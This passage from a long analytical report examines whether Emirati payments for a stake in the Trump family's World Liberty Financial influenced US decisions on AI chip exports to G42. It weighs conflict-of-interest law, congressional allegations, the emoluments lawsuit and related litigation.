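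The evidence of what Witkoff did is more mixed. In text messages the reporters read, Al Kaissi, then a government affairs executive at G42, praised Witkoff and wrote that a company official was seeking his help. According to the reporters, the company wanted help with the Commerce Department, which was moving cautiously. The messages show that G42 considered Witkoff useful, but not that he did what it wanted. The White House denied that the executive had asked for such help, and said that Witkoff was "briefed" on the chip talks but "did not participate". It also denied that he met Sheikh Tahnoon on his December 2024 trip to the UAE, although a person briefed on the trip told the newspaper that he had.

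The Emiratis also wanted the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC to build a factory in the UAE. People with knowledge of the talks said Witkoff at first advised against pressing for it, but that he and Sacks later supported it. The White House said Witkoff was not in those meetings. The final agreement did not include the factory.

Sacks was connected to both Emirati money and USD1 through Craft Ventures, the investment firm he helped start and where he still worked. The Abu Dhabi Investment Authority, now overseen by Sheikh Tahnoon, and Saudi Arabia's sovereign fund were early investors. A spokeswoman said the Emirati money was a "tiny percentage" of Craft's funds. Craft had also invested in BitGo, the issuer of USD1. BitGo's fee on MGX's $2 billion would be around $6 million a year, of which Craft could claim only part through its stake.

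Fiacc Larkin became World Liberty's "chief strategic adviser" in January 2025 while he was G42's head of crypto. An employee of the company seeking the chips was therefore helping the president's family business make money. Larkin did not respond to the reporters, and G42 said only that it had strict rules on outside work and conflicts of interest. The share sale, which the newspaper did not know about, offers a fairly ordinary explanation for his second job. He started the month Aryam signed its contract, and large investors often place their own people in a company they buy into.

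The investigation found no evidence that anyone explicitly offered one deal in return for the other. This is some evidence that no such offer was made, because the reporters spoke to officials who had opposed the chip agreement and would have had good reason to mention one. But those officials might not have known about a private conversation, and business partners can understand each other's wishes without making an offer.

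### The conflict-of-interest law

The main federal conflict-of-interest law, a criminal statute, forbids executive branch officials to take part "personally and substantially" in a government matter that would directly and predictably affect their own finances. The interests of a spouse, a minor child or an outside employer count as the official's own. Officials can comply by selling the asset or staying out of the matter. They can also get a waiver if the person who appointed them decides the interest is too small to affect their work.

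The conflict-of-interest law covers Witkoff and Sacks because both worked for the executive branch, but Congress left the president and vice president out of the law's definition of an officer or employee. The usual justification is that a president who had to stay out of every matter affecting his investments could not do the job. Trump has said that conflict-of-interest laws do not apply to him.

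Sacks received a waiver on 31 March 2025, less than two weeks after Sheikh Tahnoon announced that the two had discussed AI "investment opportunities". The White House counsel, David Warrington, wrote that AI investments made up less than 2% of Sacks's holdings and less than 1% of Craft's, and that both were selling almost all of what remained. Such percentages can still be a lot of money for a wealthy investor. Another waiver said that Craft's stake in BitGo was too small to affect Sacks's work.

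The White House said Sacks had "no financial interest in the U.A.E. chip deal" and joined the negotiations only in May, but the Times describes him arguing for the chip sales in meetings from late April. Craft's spokeswoman said Sacks had completed the promised sales, but would not say when.

Whether Witkoff broke the criminal conflict-of-interest law depends largely on whether he took part in the chip talks, which is why the White House distinguishes between being briefed and participating. The law counts his own stake in World Liberty but not his adult son's interests, although separate ethics rules restrict work on matters involving close relatives. A prosecutor would still have to show that the chip agreement directly affected the value of Witkoff's stake, which would be difficult without proof that the two deals depended on each other. Three ethics lawyers told the newspaper that the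 deals violated longstanding norms, a broader charge than breaking the law.

World Liberty said in May 2025 that Witkoff was fully divesting. A disclosure released that September showed he still had a financial interest in the company in August, three months after the chip framework. The White House said he was "still in the process of divesting" and was working with ethics officials to comply fully with the rules.

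## The allegation that money bought chip access, and the replies

Democrats in Congress began asking about Emirati money before they knew that Sheikh Tahnoon had bought into World Liberty. In June 2025 they suspected that MGX had chosen the Trump family's stablecoin to please the president. A year later they alleged that Emirati payments might have bought a series of American decisions, including those on chips.

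### The letter to MGX and Binance

Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, and her colleague Jeff Merkley wrote to the chief executives of MGX and Binance on 10 June 2025 (Senate Banking Committee, 2025). They asked whether the companies had picked USD1 "to curry favor" with Trump, his family and his administration, which other currencies the companies had considered, and whether anybody had worked out how much World Liberty would earn. They didn't mention chips, although Trump had unveiled the Abu Dhabi campus less than four weeks earlier.

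World Liberty's lawyers had already defended the payment to the senators. They wrote on 29 May that without USD1 the parties would have settled in a foreign currency, "most likely UAE dirhams", and that the stablecoin had therefore kept a large transaction in dollars. This explains why someone might want a dollar stablecoin, but not why MGX wanted one that World Liberty had only just launched.

The dirham claim also fits badly with the dates. A Reuters headline of 12 March 2025, which Senate Banking Democrats cite in their later report, already described MGX as buying into Binance "with $2 bln of crypto". World Liberty announced USD1 thirteen days later. Either MGX had privately chosen USD1 before the announcement, or it planned to pay in a different cryptocurrency, in which case dirhams were not the likely alternative.

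### The ten policy actions

The allegation changed when the Wall Street Journal revealed the share sale in January 2026. World Liberty called any link between the sale and the chips "100% false". On 5 February, Warren and three other Democrats introduced a resolution urging the Senate to condemn the chip exports to the UAE and call for their reversal, according to the Senate Banking Committee (2026).

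In June the committee's Democratic staff published *American National Security for Sale*, which lists ten actions that they said had benefited the UAE. The right-hand column below gives context for each.

| Date | Action on the Democrats' list | Context |
|---|---|---|
| 31 March 2025 | A Treasury-led committee clears G42's investment in the chip designer Cerebras | The review began under Biden |
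| 8 May 2025 | The Treasury announces a fast track for known foreign investors | Not limited to the UAE |
| 13 May 2025 | The Commerce Department rescinds the AI Diffusion rule | Ended the caps for every middle-tier country |
| 13 May 2025 | The State Department approves $1.4 billion of arms sales | Helicopters and F-16 parts, for the UAE alone |
| Mid-May 2025 | The two governments agree on up to 500,000 chips a year | Preliminary, and specific to the UAE |
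| 29 May 2025 | The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) drops its lawsuit against Binance | The agency had already ended most of its crypto cases |
| 22 October 2025 | Trump pardons Binance's founder, Changpeng Zhao | Concerns one person |
| 19 November 2025 | The Commerce Department authorises chips for G42 | Saudi Arabia's Humain got the same number |
| 22 January 2026 | MGX gains 15% of TikTok's American business | Oracle and Silver Lake also invested |
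| 23 February 2026 | G42 announces its role in Pax Silica, a State Department programme | Concerns the security of the chip supply chain |

Five of the ten entries concern AI chips, but only three record steps that widened access to American exports: the end of the Diffusion rule, the May framework and G42's November licence. The Pax Silica entry records an announcement by G42 rather than a new permission to buy anything. The Democrats object that G42 could now help shape the security standards for its own purchases, which is a reasonable worry about the programme even if nobody paid for it.

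The arms sale is one of the stronger examples. The administration rushed it through over the objections of members of Congress, who pointed to evidence that the UAE was arming the Rapid Support Forces, a party to the war in Sudan. But the United States was selling weapons to the UAE long before World Liberty existed.

The Democrats' list also includes only benefits. It leaves out the months G42 spent waiting while American companies got their licences, and the chip factory the Emiratis wanted and did not get. It doesn't compare the UAE with other rich American partners either, so readers can't tell whether ten favourable actions in eleven months is unusual. The dating sometimes makes events look closer together than they were. The Democrats put the Treasury's fast track "less than one week" after the $2 billion deal, but it came exactly a week after the Dubai announcement and eight weeks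 after MGX's investment became public.

The main claim is more careful: the decisions "raise the possibility" of a pay-to-play scheme. On 23 June Warren and the senior Democrats on four other Senate panels asked the Republican chairmen for hearings on whether the investment had influenced policy. They wrote in a letter on the Senate Banking Committee (2026) website that officials should explain under oath what they knew about the payments and when.

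### Binance and Zhao's pardon

The Democrats write in their executive summary that the UAE benefited from "overturned convictions for UAE-based crypto companies". Nothing on their list fits this description. The SEC accused Binance of illegally serving American customers and mixing their funds, but this was a civil lawsuit and never produced a conviction. Trump pardoned Zhao, who had pleaded guilty in 2023 to failing to maintain an effective programme against money laundering. A pardon forgives an offence, but only a court can overturn a conviction. Binance also pleaded guilty, and the Democrats cite no pardon for the company.

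Calling Binance "UAE-based" is also a stretch for most of the period. By the Democrats' own account, Binance had its headquarters in the UAE as of December 2025, after both the dropped lawsuit and the pardon. Warren and Merkley addressed their June 2025 letter to its chief executive care of an office in the Cayman Islands. The Democrats could have made a better argument from MGX's part-ownership of Binance, which dated from March 2025, because anything that raised the exchange's value also raised the value of Sheikh Tahnoon's investment.

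The dropped lawsuit is weak evidence of a favour, because the SEC was abandoning crypto cases across the industry. The pardon is harder to explain that way. Binance had written the basic code for USD1, according to Bloomberg reporting that the Democrats quote, and it held about $2 billion of the coin when Trump pardoned Zhao, its founder. CBS News reported that in a *60 Minutes* interview soon afterwards, Trump said of Zhao, "I don't know who he is". He explained the pardon by saying he had heard that Zhao's prosecution was a Biden witch hunt, but he did not say who had told him so. World Liberty denied any involvement in the pardon, according to CBS News' *Trump says "I know nothing about it"*.

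Even proof that Zhao's pardon was a reward for helping USD1 would not settle whether money bought access to chips. Zhao and Binance would have earned that reward, but the chips went to other companies after negotiations with other officials.

### The July 2026 rule

The rule of 10 July 2026, which exempted G42 from chip licences, is the decision that best suits the Democrats' argument, but it came a few weeks after they published their list. Warren called the rule a "corrupt deal" the same day in the Senate Banking Committee's *Senator Warren Statement on Trump Administration's Removing Export Controls on AI Chips* (2026), and demanded that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick testify. This was a much stronger claim than the "possibility" in the staff report. She had two new facts, the rule and Trump's disclosure of $263 million from the share sale, but neither was evidence that anyone had agreed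 to an exchange.

Her letter to Lutnick of 5 August, also on the Senate Banking Committee (2026) website, is more useful because she asks for documents. She requested any analysis of the risk that Chinese military or intelligence agencies would get access to G42's chips, and asked whether the Defense, State or Energy departments had objected. She cited a Politico report that the administration had overruled its career staff, and a Journal report that American intelligence had intercepted Chinese communications about using G42 to steal technology.

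If the staff did object, that strengthens the case that the rule was risky, but it is weaker evidence of motive, since presidents also overrule export control officials for diplomatic reasons. Warren cites a possible diplomatic reason in her footnotes. Her source for the Emirati investment in World Liberty is a Journal article whose headline presents the chips as a reward for Emirati support in the Iran war, but she never mentions the war as an explanation in her letter. She also writes that G42 gained licence-free access to "other sensitive U.S. technology" besides chips, but the rule gave that access to Emirati government agencies, not to G42.

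Two House Democrats, Sydney Kamlager-Dove and Gregory Meeks, also sent Lutnick a letter on 19 August. They complained that the department had loosened the controls without offering a justification or evidence that it had reduced the risk of diversion (Office of Rep. Kamlager-Dove, 2026). The department had given reasons, mainly Emirati help against Iran and investment in the United States, but these are reasons to reward the UAE and don't show that the chips would be safe there.

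Warren has sponsored chip security bills with the Republican senators Jim Banks and Tom Cotton, so concern about where the chips end up is bipartisan. But only Democrats signed the letters alleging that money influenced the decisions.

### What Trump and the Emiratis answered

Trump has mainly replied that he did not know about the sale. When he first denied knowing about it, in February 2026, he said of his family, "I guess they get investments from different people," according to Bloomberg Government. Asked again on *60 Minutes* that November, he confirmed that he co-owned World Liberty but said he knew nothing about its Emirati investors, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Confirms He Co-Owns Crypto Firm but Says 'I Know Nothing'* (2026).

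This answer matters because a president cannot trade chips for a payment he does not know about. He may not have known about it in the spring of 2025, and no public document contradicts that. By November 2026 the answer could not be literally true, because reporters had asked him about the deal nine months earlier and his own financial disclosure, which federal officials must certify, had since listed the proceeds. He may have meant that he did not know the details, or that he had known nothing at the time. Even if he did not know, that would not clear everyone else, since Eric Trump signed the contract and Steve Witkoff's family received part of the money.

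The White House has defended the president in more general terms, maintaining that he did nothing improper (Reed, 2026, *Democrats in Congress demand answers over Trump's $1.2 billion crypto earnings disclosure*). The fullest account of the purchase from the Emirati side comes from the unnamed person who told the Journal that the investors had reviewed it for months, which would make it an ordinary commercial decision.

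### How strong the inference is

Without a document or witness describing an exchange, the case depends on circumstantial evidence. A fair way to judge each circumstance is to ask how likely it would have been without one.

The timing would probably have looked much the same if the money had had no influence. New administrations make many decisions in their first months, and exporters were due to start complying with Biden's Diffusion rule on 15 May 2025, so the Commerce Department had to act by then. Trump's Gulf tour gave both governments a date for announcing the framework. Later decisions were further from the share sale, with G42's licence coming ten months after it and the July 2026 exemption almost eighteen months after it.

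The secrecy is also weaker evidence than it appears, because the Trumps and Sheikh Tahnoon had good reason to hide a politically embarrassing purchase even if it was only a purchase. But it meant that officials who argued against the chip proposal in May 2025 could not point out that the chip buyer's chairman owned almost half of the president's family company. The public did not know, and the officials probably didn't either.

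The terms of the sale are the most suspicious part. Aryam got no share of the token revenue, and the reported payments went mostly to the owners' families. An investor might accept these terms because it expected the stablecoin to succeed or because it wanted the goodwill of the next president, and the second motive more easily explains why Aryam went without the revenue. But goodwill is less specific than an exchange of money for chips. The Emiratis also wanted weapons, quicker investment approvals and probably other things they could not yet predict, and a friendship with the president could help with all of them without an explicit deal.

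Two of G42's top people joined World Liberty's board while G42 was seeking chips. This would have made a bargain easy to arrange, because they could have passed on a message without any government record of it. But the appointments don't show that a bargain was made, because an innocent deal could have included them too.

There were also policy reasons for the chip access that did not depend on World Liberty. Nvidia and Oracle had fought the caps before Trump took office, David Sacks argued openly for selling chips to the Gulf, and Humain received the same allocation as G42. The administration would very likely have loosened controls on the UAE anyway. There is fairly good evidence that the Emirati side was buying goodwill, but only weak evidence that it bought the chips.

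Even without an agreement, officials may have been a little more generous to G42, or a little less willing to listen to objections, because they knew that the president's family or his envoy did business with its chairman. The officials themselves might not have noticed this bias. It could have affected details such as the share of chips that the May framework set aside for G42, which was one fifth.

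### A conflict of interest without an exchange

In a bribery case, a prosecutor has to prove that an official agreed to be influenced in return for something of value. The agreement can be unspoken, and juries may infer it from conduct. Trump may never face such a case, because the Supreme Court ruled in 2024 that presidents have broad immunity from prosecution for official acts.

An official has a conflict of interest when a private interest could affect a public decision, even without an agreement, and even if the decision is a good one. By that definition Trump had one, because his administration was deciding how many chips to allow a company whose chairman was paying hundreds of millions of dollars for part of the president's family business. Trump's trust does not remove the conflict, because he still benefits from the money. The criminal conflict-of-interest law exempts presidents,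 so the charge is an ethical one unless some other law applies.

### The emoluments lawsuit

The Foreign Emoluments Clause might apply. It forbids federal officeholders to accept any "present, Emolument, Office, or Title" from a foreign state without the consent of Congress, whether or not the state gets anything in return, so a plaintiff would not have to prove that anyone traded chips for money.

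A shareholder in Circle, a stablecoin issuer that competes with World Liberty, sued under the clause on 22 October 2026. IBTimes UK's *Trump Family's $500 Million Crypto Deal Faces Fresh Questions* (2026) describes renewed scrutiny of the sale's timing and of the chip approvals that followed. The lawsuit may fail before any judge considers either issue, because plaintiffs in federal court must have standing, which requires a concrete injury that the defendant caused and the court can remedy. The shareholder can presumably argue that foreign money for USD1 took business from Circle and lowered the value of its shares. But courts usually treat that as an injury to the company, which must bring its own suit, and causation could be hard to show because share prices fall for many reasons.

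During Trump's first term, one appeals court ruled that individual members of Congress lacked standing to enforce the emoluments clause. Another let competitors of Trump's hotels and restaurants proceed with their suit, which is the more helpful precedent for a Circle investor. The Supreme Court ordered that case dismissed as moot after Trump left office, so it never decided what counts as an emolument.

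If the court finds that the plaintiff in the new case has standing, their position will be stronger on the second $250 million, and on any income from the stablecoin since, than on the first payment, which has received most of the attention. Trump was not yet president when his son signed the contract on 16 January 2025, and Aryam paid the first instalment up front. The second was due that July, after Trump had taken office.

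The court would also have to decide whether Sheikh Tahnoon's money counts as a foreign state's. That would be hard, as even the Democrats' documents from June 2026 describe MGX differently. The staff report describes it as owned by the sheikh, while the letter asking for hearings calls it "state-backed". The same question applies to Aryam, where co-investors complicate it further.

### Justin Sun's case

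A legal dispute between World Liberty and Justin Sun, one of its biggest customers, could reveal more about the ownership. Sun sued the company in April 2026, claiming that it had deceived him into buying WLFI and then frozen his tokens. He says the tokens were worth as much as $1 billion, according to CBS News' *Crypto billionaire Justin Sun sues Trump family's World Liberty Financial, alleging fraud*. World Liberty sued him for defamation in May.

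Sun sued in federal court, which could hear the case only if the two sides had the right mix of citizenships. World Liberty counts as a citizen of every place where its owners are citizens. It first told the court it was a citizen only of Florida. On 20 August the judge kept some of Sun's claims in federal court and sent others to arbitration. Six days later, the company listed 22 entities in its chain of ownership and added Delaware, Puerto Rico and the UAE to its citizenships. World Liberty argued that the federal court had no power over the case because there were foreigners on both sides.

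Sun asked the court on 2 November to punish World Liberty and its lawyers for the late disclosure, and said he would file again in a California state court. According to the Taiwanese outlet 品傳媒's *孫宇晨聲請制裁World Liberty 指川普家族相關專案隱瞞阿聯國籍* (2026), he argues that World Liberty presented itself as an American project when it was selling tokens, then cited its Emirati owners when it wanted to leave federal court. The company was probably not trying to keep the sale secret by then, since its spokesman had confirmed it months before. The late disclosure may have been careless or tactical. For anyone interested in the chips, the list of 22 entities may be more useful than the ruling on sanctions, because it could help identify the sheikh's co-investors.

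### Congress from January 2027

Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, and their committee chairs can then issue subpoenas. Politico expects a "sea change" in oversight of Trump's crypto ventures, according to Political Wire's *Democrats Target Trump's Crypto Businesses* (2026).

Democrats have already begun to prepare for an inquiry. On 18 November, House Oversight Democrats (2026) told Eric Trump to preserve all records relevant to their investigation of the family's businesses, and described his role at World Liberty as part of "pay-to-play schemes". Their letter does not mention the UAE or chips. A week earlier, Democrats had asked the Commerce Department, the State Department and the White House to preserve records on Nvidia chips that reached China or might be diverted there. That letter, posted on the Senate Banking Committee (2026) website, does not mention World Liberty.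 An inquiry into whether money for World Liberty was connected to the UAE's chip access would have to cover both subjects.

Some of the government's records may be available without a subpoena. In July 2026 Warren used a statutory power to demand information about the enforcement of chip controls on China (Senate Banking Committee, *Warren Invokes Power Under Statute*, 2026). She could presumably demand the same information about the UAE. The internal memos on G42's licence and exemption would show what reasons officials gave at the time and who pressed them to hurry.

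The private messages will be harder to get. House Democrats subpoenaed Trump's accountants in 2019 and did not start receiving the documents until 2022, after the Supreme Court had told lower courts to examine such demands more strictly. An American subpoena can reach World Liberty, BitGo and Aryam's Delaware company, but not Sheikh Tahnoon or the records he keeps in Abu Dhabi.
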